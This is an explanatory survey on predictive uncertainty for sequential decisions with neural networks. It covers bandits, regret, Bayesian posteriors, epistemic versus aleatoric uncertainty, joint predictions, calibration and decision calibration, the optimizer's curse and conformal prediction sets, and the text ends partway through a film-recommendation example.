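# Predictive uncertainty for sequential decisions with neural networks: calibration, joint predictions and exploration

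## Sequential choice and the uncertainty of a prediction

In a sequential decision problem, an agent acts, observes the result, and acts again. The agent may be a physician choosing treatments for a series of patients, a website choosing which advert to show each visitor, or a program choosing moves in a game. Often a neural network predicts how well each action is likely to turn out, and the agent acts on those predictions. Research on predictive uncertainty for sequential decisions studies what else the predictions must contain. Because the agent will choose again, it also needs to know how much a few more trials could change each estimate.

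Sequential choice is difficult because the agent's own choices produce its dataset, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the dataset is fixed. Each choice reveals only its own result. A physician who prescribes drug A learns how the patient responds to drug A, but not how the same patient would have responded to drug B. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, call this partial feedback. Because of it, the agent has to both exploit, which means getting as much reward as it can with the information it has, and explore, which means acting to get better information for later.

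### Bandits, Markov decision processes and regret

The simplest such problem is the bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions. Each choice yields a reward from that action's unknown distribution and does not change the situation. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) retells the story of a gambler who faces several levers with unlisted payouts and can learn about them only by pulling. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) dates the problem to the 1930s and lists advert placement and packet routing among its modern uses.

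Suppose there are $A$ actions and $T$ rounds, and write $f(a)$ for the mean reward of action $a$. The usual yardstick is regret, the expected reward lost relative to always taking the best action $a^*$:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( f(a^*) - \mathbb{E}[f(a_t)] \big).$$

Regret counts every round, so a physician who harms many patients before finding the best drug has high regret. With a sound method, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so the average regret per round approaches zero.

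The obvious method, acting greedily, fails this test. A greedy agent tries each action once and then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. With probability 1/4, the better action gives 0 on its first trial. The agent then never tries it again and loses 1/4 in expected reward each later round, or about 250 over 1,000 rounds. This happens because the agent gets only partial feedback, seeing the reward of the action it takes but not of the other. If it saw both rewards each round, the averages would soon become accurate and the greedy method would work.

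Two extensions bring the bandit closer to real problems. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees an input before it chooses, such as a patient's history. A neural network is useful here because it can generalise from one patient to another. In a Markov decision process (MDP), actions yield rewards and also change the state the agent is in. For example, a physician might see one patient three times. The state is the patient's condition, stable or worse; the action is one of two drugs; and the horizon, the number of steps over which rewards count, is three. A policy specifies an action for every state and step. With two possible conditions at each of three visits, a policy must specify six actions, so even this toy problem has $2^6 = 64$ deterministic policies. A drug with a poor immediate effect may still belong to the best policy if it brings the patient into a condition where the next drug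 works well.

In an MDP that restarts after each episode, regret compares the expected total reward of the policy used in each episode with that of the best policy. An MDP with a single state and a horizon of one is a bandit.

### A prior and a posterior over environments

To reason about what it might learn, an agent needs some representation of the environments it could be in. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, treat the environment as a random variable $\mathcal{E}$: a rule that assigns probabilities to outcomes for each input. The randomness stands for the agent's ignorance; the drug itself has one fixed effect. Before any data, the agent's probabilities over possible environments form the prior. After data $\mathcal{D}$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

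$$p(\mathcal{E} \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{E})\, p(\mathcal{D} \mid \mathcal{E}).$$

For one advert, let $\theta$ be the unknown probability that a visitor clicks. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$, with density proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$ and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ is flat, so every click rate is equally plausible. Suppose the first of three visitors clicks and the other two do not. The probability of that sequence is $\theta(1-\theta)^2$. With the flat prior, the posterior density is proportional to this probability, so the posterior is $\text{Beta}(2,3)$. In general, each click adds one to $\alpha$ and each non-click adds one to $\beta$. The mean moves from 1/2 to 2/3 after the click, back to 1/2, and then to 2/5, while the standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.20 over the three visitors.

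With several actions, the spread of the posterior starts to matter. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has tried actions 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and action 3 only five times, with 2 successes. From flat priors, the posterior means are about 0.60, 0.40 and 0.43. Actions 2 and 3 have similar means, but action 2 has practically no chance of being the best, while action 3 has a chance of about 18% because five trials leave room for a true success rate above 0.6. An agent with many rounds left should therefore try action 3 again but not action 2.

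An agent that computes the posterior but uses only its mean to choose actions is still greedy. In another example from Russo and colleagues, three actions succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the agent tries the worst one first and sees two successes. Its posterior mean for that action is then 3/4, against 1/2 for the two untried actions, so it continues. More data pull the mean towards 0.7, which is still well above 1/2, and the agent settles on the worst action with growing confidence.

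### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Actions 2 and 3 differ in epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in outcomes that remains however much data the agent gathers. Even if $\theta$ were known exactly, nobody could say whether the next visitor will click. Which uncertainty counts as epistemic and which as aleatoric depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which most analyses treat as aleatoric, although someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the landing better than chance.

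For a yes-or-no outcome $Y$ with unknown success rate $\theta$, the variance splits exactly into the two kinds:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The total variance of the next outcome is nearly the same for actions 2 and 3, at 0.240 and 0.245. But the epistemic part is 0.0002 for action 2, about a thousandth of the total, and 0.031 for action 3, about an eighth. Machine-learning papers more often make this split with entropy, where the epistemic part is the entropy of the prediction minus the average entropy that would remain if the model's parameters were known. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, describe this difference as the information that one more outcome would give about the parameters, and warn that it means little unless the prior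 and the model suit the problem.

Researchers dispute the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, found that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. For example, a learner who knows that a coin always lands on the same side, but not which side, has maximal epistemic uncertainty under one definition and almost none under another. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the standard entropy-based measure contradicts the definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data can remove. In Young's example, no amount of data from the usual source reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation from another source removes it.

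A greedy agent puts itself in the position Young describes. It can repeat the same action another million times and learn nothing about the action it abandoned, though a few trials of the abandoned action would help a great deal. For an agent that chooses its own data, the useful definition of "epistemic" uncertainty is uncertainty that one of its available actions could reduce.

### Marginal and joint predictions

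A neural network usually outputs a prediction without an explicit posterior, so the distinction can only appear in its predictions. Let $x_1, \dots, x_\tau$ be inputs and $y_1, \dots, y_\tau$ their outcomes. A marginal prediction is a distribution over the outcome for one input, $\hat{P}(y_1 \mid x_1)$. A joint prediction is a distribution over the outcomes for several inputs, $\hat{P}(y_1, \dots, y_\tau \mid x_1, \dots, x_\tau)$ with $\tau > 1$, and includes how the outcomes depend on one another. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is normally checked on marginal predictions.

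If the agent knew the environment, the joint prediction would add nothing. In the setting of Wen and colleagues, outcomes are independent once the environment is fixed, and their joint probability is a plain product. An agent that does not know the environment must average that product over the posterior:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_\tau \mid x_1, \dots, x_\tau, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \prod_{i=1}^{\tau} \mathcal{E}(y_i \mid x_i) \,\middle|\, \mathcal{D} \right].$$

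The average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages, and the outcomes become dependent.

Suppose a new drug has a 0.5 probability of working. If it works, a young patient recovers with probability 0.8 and an old one with probability 0.6; if it does not, each recovers with probability 0.2. The marginal predictions are 0.5 for the young patient and 0.4 for the old one, and multiplying them gives 0.20 for both recovering. The correct joint probability is the average of $0.8 \times 0.6$ and $0.2 \times 0.2$, which is 0.26. If the young patient recovers, the forecast for the old one therefore rises from 0.40 to $0.26/0.5 = 0.52$. The forecast rises because the recovery is evidence that the drug works and the old patient takes the same drug, even though neither patient affects the other.

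For repeated trials of a single action, the covariance between two outcomes equals $\text{Var}(\theta)$, the epistemic term in the variance formula above. It is 0.031 for action 3 and 0.0002 for action 2, a difference that cannot be seen from their marginal predictions, 0.43 and 0.40. Marginal predictions can even be identical when the covariances differ, as with a coin known to be fair and a coin that always lands heads or always lands tails. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses this pair to distinguish marginal from joint predictions.

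### Log loss and KL divergence

Log loss, also called cross-entropy loss, scores a prediction as minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.5 for an event that occurs has a log loss of 0.69. For a joint prediction, the same definition applies to the probability assigned to the whole set of outcomes.

Some log loss is unavoidable when outcomes are random. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence isolates the rest. It is the expected extra log loss from using a distribution $q$ in place of the correct one $p$:

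$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

For the earlier advert with a flat prior, the correct joint prediction for the next two visitors gives probability 1/3 to two clicks, 1/3 to none, and 1/6 to each of the two mixed results. A forecaster who treats the visitors as independent gives 1/4 to each of the four outcomes. Both forecasts assign each visitor a click probability of 1/2, so the divergence between them is zero on single visitors, but it is 0.057 on pairs.

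KL divergence requires the correct distribution, which is rarely available outside simulations, whereas log loss needs only test data. Wen and colleagues show that both rank agents the same way, because they differ by a constant that doesn't depend on the agent. Wen and colleagues take the exact posterior's prediction as the correct distribution, so a perfect reasoner scores zero. Osband and colleagues instead use the prediction of someone who knows the environment, so even a perfect reasoner has a positive score when it has little data.

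The loss also determines how to measure uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) draws on older decision theory to define the uncertainty in a belief as the loss an agent expects when it makes the best choice given that belief. This uncertainty is the variance under squared error and the entropy under log loss, so the two versions of the epistemic–aleatoric split correspond to different losses.

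### Exploration that ignores uncertainty

Epsilon-greedy, the standard baseline for exploration, takes the action with the highest estimated reward with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise picks one uniformly at random. Russo and colleagues class it as dithering, meaning random perturbation of greedy choices. It needs only one estimate per action and no measure of confidence, but it avoids the failure of pure greed because it eventually tries every action.

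Exploring at random wastes trials. If the agent with 600, 400 and 2 successes plays another 1,000 rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 100 of its choices will be random, or about 33 for each action. The 33 random trials of action 2 lose an average of 0.2 successes each, or nearly seven in total, even though action 2 has no realistic chance of being best. The agent still has something to learn about action 3, but gives it only the same number of random trials. The waste grows with the number of actions. If there were 98 actions like action 2, they would take up 98% of the random trials.

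Foster and Rakhlin bound the regret of exploring at random. The random choices add at most $\varepsilon T$ to the regret. They give each action roughly $\varepsilon t / A$ trials by round $t$, and the errors that remain in the estimates add a further term of order $\sqrt{AT/\varepsilon}$. Balancing the two terms gives $\varepsilon$ of order $(A/T)^{1/3}$ and a regret of order $A^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Methods that track how uncertain each estimate is can reach a regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$, which is the best possible order in the worst case. For ten actions and a million rounds, the two rates give regrets of about 21,500 and 3,200, leaving out constants and logarithms.

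In a bandit, then, epsilon-greedy is slow but still learns. But in an MDP where reward arrives only after one particular sequence of actions, random deviations almost never produce the whole sequence. Foster and Rakhlin show that the number of episodes epsilon-greedy needs in such an MDP can grow exponentially with the horizon.

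## What calibration guarantees for a single decision

An agent that takes its uncertainty into account needs probabilities it can rely on, and the usual test of those is calibration. Let $p$ be the forecast probability of a yes-or-no outcome $y$, with $y = 1$ for yes. The forecasts are calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid p] = p,$$

so that one in five of the cases with a forecast of 0.2 turns out yes. Real forecasts never meet this condition exactly. The most common measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a forecast and the observed frequency among the cases that received it:

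$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\, \mathbb{E}[y \mid p] - p \,\big|.$$

Suppose a model forecasts whether each of 100 patients has a certain disease.

| Forecast | Patients | With the disease | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 15 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The expected calibration error is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.09$.

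### Calibrated but uninformative

In the table, 44 of the 100 patients have the disease. A forecaster who states 0.44 for every patient has zero calibration error but does not distinguish between patients. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of weather that alternates between rainy and sunny days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on sunny days, another gives 50% every day, and both are perfectly calibrated.

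Proper scores separate the two. A score is proper if a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating the true probability. Log loss is proper, and so is the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$. Write $q$ for the observed frequency among the cases with forecast $p$, and $\bar{y}$ for the overall frequency, or base rate. Among the cases with forecast $p$, the average of $(p-y)^2$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Averaging over all forecasts gives

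$$\mathbb{E}(p-y)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(p-q)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(q-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}).$$

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases into groups with different observed frequencies. For the table, the Brier score is $0.013 - 0.024 + 0.246 = 0.235$. The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but scores worse, at 0.246, because it has no resolution. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves the same kind of split for every proper score it considers. Under log loss, the calibration term becomes the average KL divergence between the observed frequency and the forecast.

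### Acting on a calibrated forecast

Calibration does guarantee something to a person who has to act on the forecast. Let $u(a,y)$ be the payoff of action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and let

$$U(p,a) = p\,u(a,1) + (1-p)\,u(a,0)$$

be the payoff that the forecast implies. The decision maker takes the action $a^*(p)$ with the highest $U(p,a)$. If the forecasts are calibrated, a fraction $p$ of the cases with forecast $p$ turn out yes, so for every action $a$,

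$$\mathbb{E}[u(a,y) \mid p] = U(p,a).$$

Setting $a = a^*(p)$ shows that the decision maker earns, on average, exactly the payoff implied by the forecast. Any other rule $\delta$ that picks an action from the forecast earns $U(p,\delta(p))$, which is at most $U(p,a^*(p))$. These rules include fixed relabellings, such as "whenever I would have treated, I do nothing instead", so no relabelling can increase the average payoff. The most a decision maker could have gained by relabelling is called swap regret.

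*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who carries an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain exceeds 50%. The forecast is 20% on half the days and 80% on the other half. If the forecasts are calibrated, the person makes the right choice on 80% of days, as expected, and has no reason to swap one choice for the other.

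The model in the table is miscalibrated, and how much harm this does depends on the decision. Suppose a physician treats patients with a forecast of at least 0.5 and counts a decision as right when it matches the disease. The forecasts imply 73 right decisions in 100, but the physician gets 64. Replacing the forecasts with the observed frequencies would not change any decision, because each frequency is on the same side of 0.5 as its forecast. Now suppose that treatment carries a loss of 1 and prevents a loss of 4 in a patient with the disease, so it reduces expected loss when the probability of disease is above 1/4. The physician leaves the 50 patients with a forecast of 0.2 untreated. Fifteen of them are ill, so the total loss is 60, whereas treating all 50 would have given a loss of 50.

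The guarantee covers only rules based on the forecast alone. A physician who relies on the base rate of 0.44 also has no swap regret in the first of these problems, but makes only 56 correct decisions. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that a doctor who has information the model lacks, such as an impression from talking to the patient, can do worse by following a calibrated forecast than by using that information.

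### From repeated games to decision calibration

The link between calibration and regret comes from game theory. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, studied two players who play a game repeatedly, each forecasting the other's next move and playing the best reply. If both players' forecasts are calibrated and each player breaks ties by a fixed rule, the long-run pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, neither player can gain by replacing one move with another every time they would have played it, so the no-relabelling property holds for both players.

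Calibrated forecasts are also easy to produce. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) showed that a forecaster who may randomise can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, which no deterministic method can do. The forecaster does not need to understand what they are forecasting, so a good calibration record is weak evidence of skill.

Each decision problem defines a proper score, in which the penalty is the payoff lost by acting on the forecast. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart prove that the regret from acting on the forecasts equals the calibration term of that score. Their regret is slightly stricter than swap regret, because the alternative action may depend on the forecast as well as on the action taken. They conclude that forecasts are calibrated in the long run exactly when no decision maker with bounded payoffs has regret. The result does not cover log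 loss, because log loss has no upper bound.

With many possible outcomes, full calibration takes too much data. A model that assigns probabilities to seven skin conditions gives a list of seven numbers, and testing it requires many patients with the same list. The number of distinct lists can grow exponentially with the number of conditions. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore asked for less. Their decision calibration requires that, for a chosen family of loss functions $\ell$ and decision rules $\delta$,

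$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat{Y}, \delta(\hat{p}(X)))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat{p}(X)))\big],$$

where $Y$ is the real outcome for input $X$ and $\hat{Y}$ is a simulated outcome drawn from the forecast $\hat{p}(X)$. A hospital can compute the left side before it knows any diagnosis. If the equation holds for the hospital's losses, it knows its average loss in advance and cannot do better by using another decision rule from the family.

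If decision makers choose among at most $K$ actions, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and classes. The recalibration method searches for the division of forecasts into $K$ groups, one per action, that shows the largest average errors. It then corrects each group by its average error and repeats. Zhao and colleagues also show that more common checks cover only narrow sets of decisions. For example, confidence calibration, which checks only the most likely class, is equivalent to decision calibration for people who must either name a class or answer "I don't know" at a fixed penalty. It does not cover a hospital choosing among treatments.

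On a dataset of skin lesions, a hypothetical hospital using a network with about 90% accuracy expected much smaller losses than it incurred. After recalibration, expected and actual losses nearly matched, but the decisions improved only slightly. Recalibration also narrowed the gap between expected and actual losses on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but by less. Zhao and colleagues caution that the guarantee holds on average over a population, not for an individual patient.

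For approximate decision calibration, *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) later bounded swap regret by a multiple of the product of the decision calibration error and the number of actions.

### Measuring calibration error by lost payoff

Expected calibration error treats a gap of 0.1 the same wherever it occurs, although the two physicians above lose different amounts from the same gaps. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, proposed the calibration decision loss (CDL) instead. It is the largest swap regret that the forecasts cause in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. The two measures are related by

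$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}.$$

For the table, these bounds put the CDL between 0.008 and 0.18. Hu and Wu also give a formula that is accurate to within a factor of two. It is based on the decision threshold at which the observed frequencies fall furthest on the wrong side. Here that threshold is 0.2, which puts the CDL between 0.05 and 0.10.

But CDL is hard to measure. If a network gives every case a slightly different forecast, each forecast occurs only once in the test data. With hindsight, a decision maker could replace each forecast with one that suits its single outcome, so even a perfectly calibrated model appears to cause large regret, however big the sample. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can both bound the swap regret of people who act on exact forecasts and shrink to zero as the sample from a calibrated model grows.

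The soft-binned version of CDL changes how people use the forecasts. Both the evaluator and the decision maker round each forecast at random to one of its two neighbours on a grid. Swap regret is then at most four times the measured error, for any number of actions. On $T$ test cases, the error of the estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ apart from logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible rate. The usual practice of sorting forecasts into bins and computing the ECE achieves $T^{-1/3}$ at best. Rounding makes each forecast less precise, but the loss seems small for most decisions.

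### Choosing the action that looks best

In the umbrella example, a single forecast determines the value of both actions. A bandit agent estimates each action's value separately and picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent picks the highest of the ten, so it overestimates the value of the action it picks by an average of 1.54. The average overestimate is 0.85 with three actions and about 2.04 with thirty.

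Picking the action with the highest estimated value favours actions whose errors happen to be positive, an effect Smith and Winkler (2006) named in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen action may still be the best available, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out, but the estimate of its value tends to be too high. This can happen with as few as two actions. If two treatments are equally good and the estimates for each have standard normal errors, choosing separately for each of 1,000 patients makes the total benefit look about 564 higher than it is.

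Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace the estimates with posterior means. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of action $i$ and $V = (V_1, \dots, V_n)$ all the estimates. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value: $\mathbb{E}[V_i \mid \mu_i] = \mu_i$. But the agent knows the estimates and not the true values, so it needs the average in the other direction, $m_i = \mathbb{E}[\mu_i \mid V]$. It then picks the action $I$ with the highest $m_i$. Since $V$ alone determines which action that is,

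$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_I \mid V] = m_I,$$

and on average the chosen action is worth what the agent expected.

Suppose the true values of the ten actions also vary, with a standard normal prior. The highest estimate then averages 2.18. Because the prior and the errors have equal variance, the posterior mean is half the estimate, so the chosen action is worth 1.09 on average. If the error variances differ between actions, correcting the estimates can also change which action is chosen. An estimate of 1.0 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 0.8, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.3.

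All of this depends on the prior. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that popularised the remedy, objected that the remedy replaces one set of fallible estimates with another. The objection is fair, but the data can help to set the prior. If an agent knows that its errors have a variance of 1 and sees ten estimates with a variance of about 1, it can infer that the true values hardly differ. A prior fitted to that spread will shrink all ten estimates towards their average. The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that different methods are suited to valuing the chosen option accurately and to choosing well.

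Calibrating each action's forecast separately does not remove the problem. Suppose the forecast probability of success is always 0.5 for drug A, while for drug B it is 0.4 for half the patients and 0.6 for the rest. B's forecasts are exactly right. A succeeds with probability 0.3 in the first group and 0.7 in the second, which averages to 0.5, so A's forecast is calibrated too. A physician who follows the higher forecast gives A to the first group, expecting a success rate of 0.5, and gets 0.3. Swapping the two drugs throughout would raise the overall success rate from 0.45 to 0.55. The forecasts have to be right on average among the cases in which the agent makes a given choice. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) explains that decision calibration ensures this by making the estimated reward of every action unbiased conditional on the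 decision.

### Actions with little or no data

A weather forecaster can check every forecast, because the weather doesn't depend on what anyone decides. A physician has partial feedback and can check only the forecasts for drugs actually given. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 past patients received drug A and 10 received drug B. The model correctly forecasts a success rate of 0.5 for A, but it forecasts 0.6 for B when the true rate is 0.2. The error of 0.4 on B adds only 0.004 to the expected calibration error. A physician who trusts the model and switches everyone from A to B would expect the success rate to rise by 0.1, but it would fall by 0.3. If nobody had received B, its forecast would not affect the measured calibration. Similarly, an agent can recalibrate a learned model of how states change only on transitions it has seen.

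In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 *Management Science* papers that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two used a fitted model to predict the outcomes of decisions that nobody had taken. The papers defended this on several grounds: the model was accurate, stable and calibrated, past treatment was random, the model family could represent the truth, or the policy was chosen and evaluated on separate data. Bastani and colleagues construct examples in which all of these hold and the reported gain is still arbitrarily larger than the real one. A model fitted to limited data needs some regularisation, a pull towards simple or average predictions. The resulting bias may be negligible across the historical data but large for the cases that a new policy singles out.

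They then simulated assigning refugees to cities, using data built so that no policy could do better than random assignment. The standard method still estimated employment gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% reported in published studies of real refugee data. The simulation does not prove the published gains false, and one of the original teams has since produced estimates that avoid the flawed method and support a real improvement.

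Such estimates use only past cases in which the decision made was the one the new policy would make, and weight each case by the inverse of that decision's probability. They are unbiased if past decisions were random with known probabilities and the new policy was chosen using other data. But if only 1% of patients received B, each of them gets a weight of 100, which makes the estimate very noisy. An action with no data can only be evaluated by trying it.

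### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible outcomes and does not require trustworthy probabilities. Hullman and colleagues describe the common split version, which uses a trained classifier and a separate calibration set of, say, 99 labelled cases. Each case gets a score that is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability, such as one minus that probability. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The prediction set for a new case contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

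Coverage follows from exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. If the new case is exchangeable with the 99 others, its true label's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it falls within the threshold at least 90% of the time. This is a stronger guarantee than most neural networks' probabilities have. It holds for any data distribution and any classifier, however badly calibrated, although a poor classifier produces larger sets.

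A prediction set can help a doctor rule out dangerous conditions or notice one that is easy to overlook. But Hullman and colleagues object that it leaves the best action undefined, because it does not rank its members. Suppose melanoma and a harmless mole are both in the set, treatment carries a loss of 1, and an untreated melanoma carries a loss of 10. The doctor should wait if the probability of melanoma is 0.05 and treat if it is 0.45, yet the set may be the same in both cases. Coverage is also an average over cases, so a method with 90% coverage overall may cover a much smaller share of patients with rare features.

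Defenders of prediction sets reply that some decision makers want protection against the worst case. Such a doctor chooses the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad, and so treats in both cases. Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that a suitable set gives these risk-averse decision makers all the information about uncertainty they need. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) extends the argument to expected loss, jointly deriving the best decision rule and sets under the worst distribution that the coverage guarantee allows. This answers the complaint that sets leave the action undefined, but only for people who accept such caution, and someone with calibrated probabilities can do better on average.

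Conformal methods are harder to apply to sequential decisions, because an agent that changes its actions changes the data it collects, and new cases are then no longer exchangeable with old ones. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) addresses a related difficulty, which is that the decision determines which outcome the set must cover. It requires coverage of the outcome that follows from the chosen action. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) updates its sets as results arrive and directly targets low total loss. It also notes that recalibrating probabilities can sometimes increase the loss from decisions.

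*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) argues against using conformal prediction sets as an agent's beliefs. The sets discard information that some decisions need, and they can change with the mix of inputs even when the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For sequential decisions, the paper recommends maintaining an ordinary probability distribution, updating it as data arrive, and applying the conformal method only as a final check.

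## Why decisions over time need joint predictions

An ordinary calibration check compares each forecast with a single outcome. An agent that will act again must also account for how that outcome would change its later forecasts. Two agents can make the same forecast for every single outcome and still differ in how they would update their later forecasts. Wen and colleagues use such cases to argue that sequential decisions need joint predictions. Their argument starts with coin tosses and ends with a bound on regret.

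### Two coins with the same forecast

Compare again the coin known to be fair with the fixed coin, which is equally likely to land heads every time or tails every time. Their marginal predictions are the same, but the predictions for two tosses of the same coin differ:

| Two tosses | Fair coin | Fixed coin |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Heads, then tails | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, then heads | 0.25 | 0 |
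| Both tails | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The agent's forecast after the first toss is the joint probability of both results divided by the marginal probability of the first. If the first toss lands heads, the predicted probability of heads on the second is $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$ for the fair coin and $0.5/0.5 = 1$ for the fixed one. The joint prediction therefore determines the agent's future marginal predictions for every result it might see.

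Osband and colleagues point out in *The Neural Testbed* that an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each head should toss the fixed coin first. It then stays with that coin after heads and switches to the fair coin after tails. The gain from starting with the fixed coin grows with the number of tosses left, but an agent that uses only the marginal predictions has no reason to prefer that coin.

A conventional classifier has the same difficulty. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that gives a drawing a 0.5 probability of being labelled "rabbit" and 0.5 of being labelled "duck". People may disagree about the drawing, or the network may have had too little data to learn that everyone gives it the same label. The network can only make a joint prediction by multiplying its marginals, which produces the fair-coin table in both cases. If everyone gives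 the same label, the multiplied prediction has a log loss of $10 \log 2 = 6.9$ on ten people's labels, while the correct joint prediction has a loss of $\log 2 = 0.69$.

*LAMB* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model agents that keep several weighted hypotheses about hidden facts. It multiplies the probabilities of the facts within each hypothesis, then averages over the hypotheses. Averaging first would discard the information that some facts exclude one another.

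### One informative action among many

Wen and colleagues extend the coins to a bandit with $K$ actions. The first $K-1$ actions are fair coins and the last is a fixed coin. An agent that starts with the last action learns everything it needs in one round. But all $K$ marginal predictions are 0.5, so an agent that relies on them can't tell which action is informative. If it chooses at random, it takes $K$ rounds on average to reach that action. A greedy agent that breaks ties by taking the first action never reaches it, because tossing a fair coin leaves that coin's forecast at 0.5.

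The agent can be in this position even if its marginal predictions are exactly right in every round. Once it has tried the last action, its forecast for that action correctly moves to 0 or 1. But before trying the action, it cannot predict that the forecast will move.

The actions in this example are independent. When actions are dependent, marginal predictions can omit even more information. For instance, an action may yield no reward but reveal which of the others is best.

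Second-order calibration extends calibration to distinguish the two coins. A second-order calibrated predictor reports a mean $m$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each input, and the true probabilities among inputs with the same report must have that mean and variance. The probability that two separate outcomes for such an input are both "yes" is $m^2 + \sigma^2$, which gives 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the fixed one. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) notes that an ordinary calibrated predictor does not distinguish two groups with a mean of 1/2, whatever their variances.

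Training such a predictor is harder than ordinary calibration. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains that the variance of single outcomes reflects only the total uncertainty, and proposes predicting pairs of outcomes for the same input. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends this to $k$ outcomes. These guarantees cover repeated outcomes for one input, but an agent may also need to know how outcomes for different inputs depend on one another.

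### Recommending two films

The film example of Wen and colleagues involves different inputs. A recommender suggests two of four films to a new user and succeeds if the user enjoys at least one. The user is equally likely to be type A or type B. The table gives the probability that the user enjoys each film.

| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
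| Type B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Type unknown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The bottom row contains the marginal predictions, and a recommender that ranks films by them picks films 3 and 4. A user of either type then dislikes both with probability $0.27 \times 0.50$, or about 13%. Films 1 and 2 each have a lower marginal probability, but almost every user enjoys exactly one of them. The 0s and 1s in the table are rounded, and about one user in 22,000 dislikes both films.

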